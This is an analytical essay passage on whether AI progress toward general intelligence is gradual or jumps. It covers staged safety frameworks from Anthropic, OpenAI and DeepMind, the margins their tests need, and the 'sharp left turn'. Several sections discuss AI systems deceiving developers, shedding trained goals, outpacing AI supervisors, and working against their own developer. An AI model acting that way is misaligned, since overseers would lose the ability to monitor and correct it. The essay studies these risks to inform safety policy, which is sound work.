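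This dispute strongly supports Yudkowsky's claim that the signs will stay arguable. It is weaker evidence about whether there is a threshold. On the continuum view, people disagree because abilities improve gradually and they draw the line in different places. Ruthenis would expect much the same disagreement about a system that had only just become general. Both sides know roughly what the models can do, and much of the argument is about which of those abilities a system needs to count as "general".

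In January, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. By October he had cut the estimate to two or three years. His list of gaps is more useful than the term "AGI" because testers can check each item separately. If the gaps close at different times, there may never be a single moment when AGI arrives. If one breakthrough closes them all within one generation of models, that would be much better evidence for a threshold than anything so far.

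## Do safety measures introduced in stages depend on gradual progress?

AI developers name particular dangerous abilities in advance, test new models for them, and promise stronger safeguards when a model comes close to having one, whether or not everyone agrees that general intelligence has arrived. A flood warning works the same way. If a levee is five meters high, officials might order an evacuation when the river reaches three, because they know roughly how fast the water can rise and how long people need to leave. If a dam bursts upstream, the water rises too fast for people to leave in time, even if everyone follows the rule.

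A staged safeguard has four parts:

1. a policy threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon
2. a test that shows how close a model is to that threshold
3. a margin, which puts the alarm some distance below the threshold
4. a safeguard that must be ready before any model reaches the threshold

The margin has to cover the progress developers make between tests, any large jump in capability from a single new model, and the chance that testers underestimated a model. Underestimates happen. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write a chain of thought or taking the best of several attempts.

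### What the frameworks require

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the original version, Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The warning threshold had a sixfold buffer, which left a margin of 1.5 times for surprises beyond the fourfold testing interval.

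In 2024 one round of tests finished three days late, and Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. In one field, the staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. They relied on rough estimates because no available technique could predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later. It was therefore already relying on gradual progress to compensate for a margin it could not measure.

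The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. For each, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control, but the policy sets no numerical buffer.

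OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High system could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical system could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High system, and while it is still developing a Critical one. When OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

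The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. The table compares it with the three companies' frameworks. The row for Google DeepMind describes its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | When the developer tests or reports | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | No number, but one threshold counts expected progress |
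| OpenAI | Before a major release | No number |
| Google DeepMind | At regular intervals | An alert score, meant to warn of any model that could reach the threshold before the next test |
| EU Code of Practice | At trigger points the company chooses, with an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months | One "appropriate" to the risk, which allows for later improvements and weak tests |

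DeepMind's alert score comes closest to a margin in the strict sense, because it is meant to cover the gap between tests. None of the four frameworks sets a general size for its margin, so outsiders cannot easily work out how large a jump each could withstand.

Anthropic builds in a margin another way in its threshold for AI research. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. This is a demanding standard, because if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

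Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of November 10 in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had published its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since a warning based on forecasts should come early. But the warning is only as reliable as the forecasts, which could be badly wrong if general intelligence is a sharp threshold.

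### Approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from DeepMind, bases this kind of planning on the assumption that AI progress will be fairly smooth relative to inputs, which it calls approximate continuity. If the assumption holds, developers can prepare for the next few steps and correct their methods as they go, without having to be ready for an arbitrarily powerful system.

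Progress need not be perfectly smooth. The researchers think developers can cope with sudden improvements that are:

1. not too large, so that no model goes from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step
2. not too frequent, so that developers can afford an emergency effort each time
3. not too general, so that a model with one new ability still has weaknesses that limit what it can do

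A jump to general intelligence would violate the third condition almost by definition, and it would also violate the first if its effects were immediate.

The researchers looked for tasks on which performance had jumped from chance to above 90 percent with a larger model. They found only a few, which they took as evidence for continuity. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test of judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. In each case the developer had used roughly ten times as much computing power or more than for the smaller model, so a model of intermediate size might have shown partial ability.

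Averages over many tasks are easier to predict. The DeepMind paper cites Gadre and colleagues, who predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. But it also cites Owen, whose predictions across a tenfold increase in computing power missed by up to 20 points. With an error that large, a model could easily pass an alarm threshold it was predicted to stay below.

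The opposing argument the researchers take most seriously is that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They answer that other technologies have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare. This is a fair reason to expect continuity in a typical technology, but it does not answer Ruthenis, who has a specific reason for thinking that general intelligence is unusual. The researchers also accept that they would have to rethink their approach if a fundamentally new way of building AI replaced the current one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

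A jump could also happen after release. If a user discovered a prompting method that made an existing model much more capable, many people could gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Tests during training would not catch this, and the developer would not have added any computing power.

The assumption does not cover calendar time, so if AI systems take over AI research, a year's worth of progress might still fit into a month, and every calendar-based schedule of tests would be too slow. The researchers reply that AI would also do much of the safety work, so the work done to prepare for each new level of ability might not shrink. For that to happen, safety research would have to speed up about as much as other AI research, and people would need good reason to trust the AI systems doing it.

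### How wide does the margin have to be?

The following example is only an illustration. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete the 200-hour project from the previous section. Let d be the number of months in which models' time horizons double, T the number of months between tests, and J the largest surprise, meaning how many months ahead of the trend a new model could be. The alarm must then sit below the threshold by a factor of at least

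2^((T + J)/d)

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives these factors:

| Months between tests | No surprise | A surprise of 7 months | A surprise of 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 12 | 39 |

Epoch AI estimates Claude Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity at seven months, with 13 months at the top of its range. With tests every six months and no surprises, the alarm should be set at about 63 hours. Allowing for a seven-month surprise lowers it to about 16 hours. Today's best models, at up to 27 hours, would already have set off the 16-hour alarm, while the 63-hour alarm would not go off for about four more months.

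Frequent testing helps less than one might hope, because a 13-month surprise requires a factor of 15 even with monthly tests. The exponent should also include the time needed to build the safeguard, so three months of preparation would raise the factor of 12 to 22. If AI research halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, tests every six months would require a factor of 10 even without a surprise.

If there is no limit on J, no margin is enough. The alarm would have to go off for every existing model, so developers would need the full safeguard from the start. DeepMind's researchers reach the same conclusion in economic terms, arguing that less predictable progress requires wider margins, which eventually nobody can afford.

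### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that AI is likely to make a jump that earlier safety work does not prepare anyone for. In this "sharp left turn", a system's abilities start to carry over to fields far from its training, but the good behavior its developers trained into it does not. His main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, and this produced hunger and sexual desire, which for a long time helped them survive and reproduce. Once people could reason about almost anything, they invented contraception, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

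People who expect this usually point to a difference between beliefs and goals. A system with false beliefs about physics will build bridges that fall down, and such failures push it toward better beliefs, but nothing comparable pushes it toward the goals its developers intended.

Ruthenis expects such a turn too. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he works through several safety methods that he expects to fail once a general mechanism takes control:

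- **Removing a dangerous skill.** Developers might find and erase the part of a model that deceives people. A system that can invent new ways of thinking could build a replacement.
- **Training good habits.** A habit of rejecting harmful plans works only on the kinds of harm it recognizes. A general mind might also reflect on the habit and get rid of it, as a person can go to therapy to overcome a phobia.
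- **Supervision by other AI systems.** Supervisors without general intelligence could not keep up. Supervisors with it would pose the same problem as the system they were watching.

He claims only that developers could not rely on a system's good values to last, not that those values would certainly break down. He also leans toward thinking that humanity is more likely than not to survive. But he thinks people must know how to aim a general intelligence precisely by the time they deploy one, because they will not get to learn from failed attempts. If he is right, developers who lack that knowledge should not build such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and call for an international halt.

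### Steps and steep slopes

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thinks much of the dispute comes from whether people picture progress as a step or a steep slope. The two look alike from a distance, but a slope would include intermediate systems, such as moderately general ones and ones that try to deceive people but do it badly.

Kulveit imagines developers who constantly test a model during training with tasks that would reveal deception. If capabilities improved gradually, they would catch clumsy attempts at deception before the model became good at it. They would have more than one chance to get alignment right, and evidence that might persuade other people. They might also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align its successors, which answers part of Ruthenis's objection to AI supervisors.

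This only works if developers build and examine the systems in between. Capabilities can improve continuously but so quickly that a model passes through every intermediate level between two tests. Developers therefore need a limit on how quickly capabilities improve, which continuity alone does not provide. Kulveit himself warns that continuity does not guarantee safety. People could align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

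The comparison with evolution also has weaknesses. If Henrich is right that human abilities grew rapidly because culture accumulated, the human case does not show that a new mental mechanism overrode old motives. Evolution also could not respond within a few generations when people invented contraception, whereas developers can stop a training run and change a model's training. But they would have to notice the problem while the model was still weak enough to correct, and Ruthenis doubts that they would.

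Kulveit suspects that people's intuitions about continuity come more from how they have learned to do mathematics and science than from particular observations about AI. That would explain why years of debate have changed few minds. It also makes individual cases hard to use as evidence, since each side can fit most of them into its own view.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

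The thresholds in Anthropic's policy did not trigger this decision, although it looks like staged safety working as intended. None of the four is about hacking. The company noticed the ability, judged it dangerous and improvised a stage outside its framework. That reflects well on the people involved, but it also shows that a list of thresholds can miss the dangerous ability that appears first.

OpenAI does have a threshold for hacking, and its model Astra came close enough to prompt a warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, announced that after a few days of tests, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI released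 GPT-6 Astra in September, only weeks after the warning.

The Mythos leap was tolerable under DeepMind's conditions because it was moderate in size and mostly confined to hacking. But such surprises may not be rare enough if Astra's results were also unexpected.

The case is less informative about a sharp threshold. Testers already had benchmarks for hacking, and Mythos Preview displayed its ability when they asked. Limiting who could use the model protected mainly against misuse by outsiders. It would do little about a model that worked against its own developer, because the company's staff would still use it.

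### Precautions that make sense either way

Some measures are worth taking whether ability rises gradually or jumps. A developer can put its main safeguards in place before training instead of waiting until release, since a model could become dangerous while only staff can use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends treating a model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case its training has failed to give it good goals. Ruthenis would not trust such safeguards to contain a mature general intelligence, but they might contain a weak one long enough for researchers to study it. Strong protection against theft is also useful in both cases, because a developer cannot recall a stolen model.

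Smaller steps between models and frequent checks during training also help under either view. If progress is continuous, they reduce the margin developers need, and if there is a threshold, they offer the best chance of catching a general mechanism early, provided someone looks for it inside the network and not just in test scores.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include outside evaluators embedded in AI companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. The evaluators would be valuable whether progress is gradual or sudden, because they could see models that the public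 never does.

Slowing progress reduces the required margin but doesn't make a sudden leap any smaller. Suppose the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 7.2 months. With tests every six months, ability then grows by a factor of 1.8 between tests instead of 3.2. A leap equal to seven months of progress at the old pace still multiplies ability by about 3.9, so the required margin under the formula falls only from 12 to about 7. Slower progress also gives people more time before a threshold, but on the threshold view, that time is useful mainly if researchers spend it learning how to align a general mechanism.

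Anthropic has also slowed down on its own, at least briefly. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January. Johnson describes a delayed release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describe a delay in training. Delaying only the release would not stop a model from crossing a threshold during training. Six weeks is also short. At METR's latest pace, time horizons grow by about a third in that time.

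Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that belief about safety more than he argues for it. The belief needs an argument more than any of his other claims do for readers who expect a sharp left turn.

The two views differ most on what developers can learn from releasing models widely. DeepMind's researchers value wide release because users often discover abilities that a company has missed. Ruthenis would expect those lessons to be mostly about fixed skills, and so of little use after the threshold.

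Being able to stop quickly is useful on either view, but competition makes it hard for a company to promise to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that meets its threshold for AI research, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. When progress is gradual and several companies are close together, a company will rarely have such evidence. A company that crossed a sharp threshold alone might well have the necessary lead, but if the first general intelligence looks like a strong narrow system, the company might not know it had crossed the threshold.
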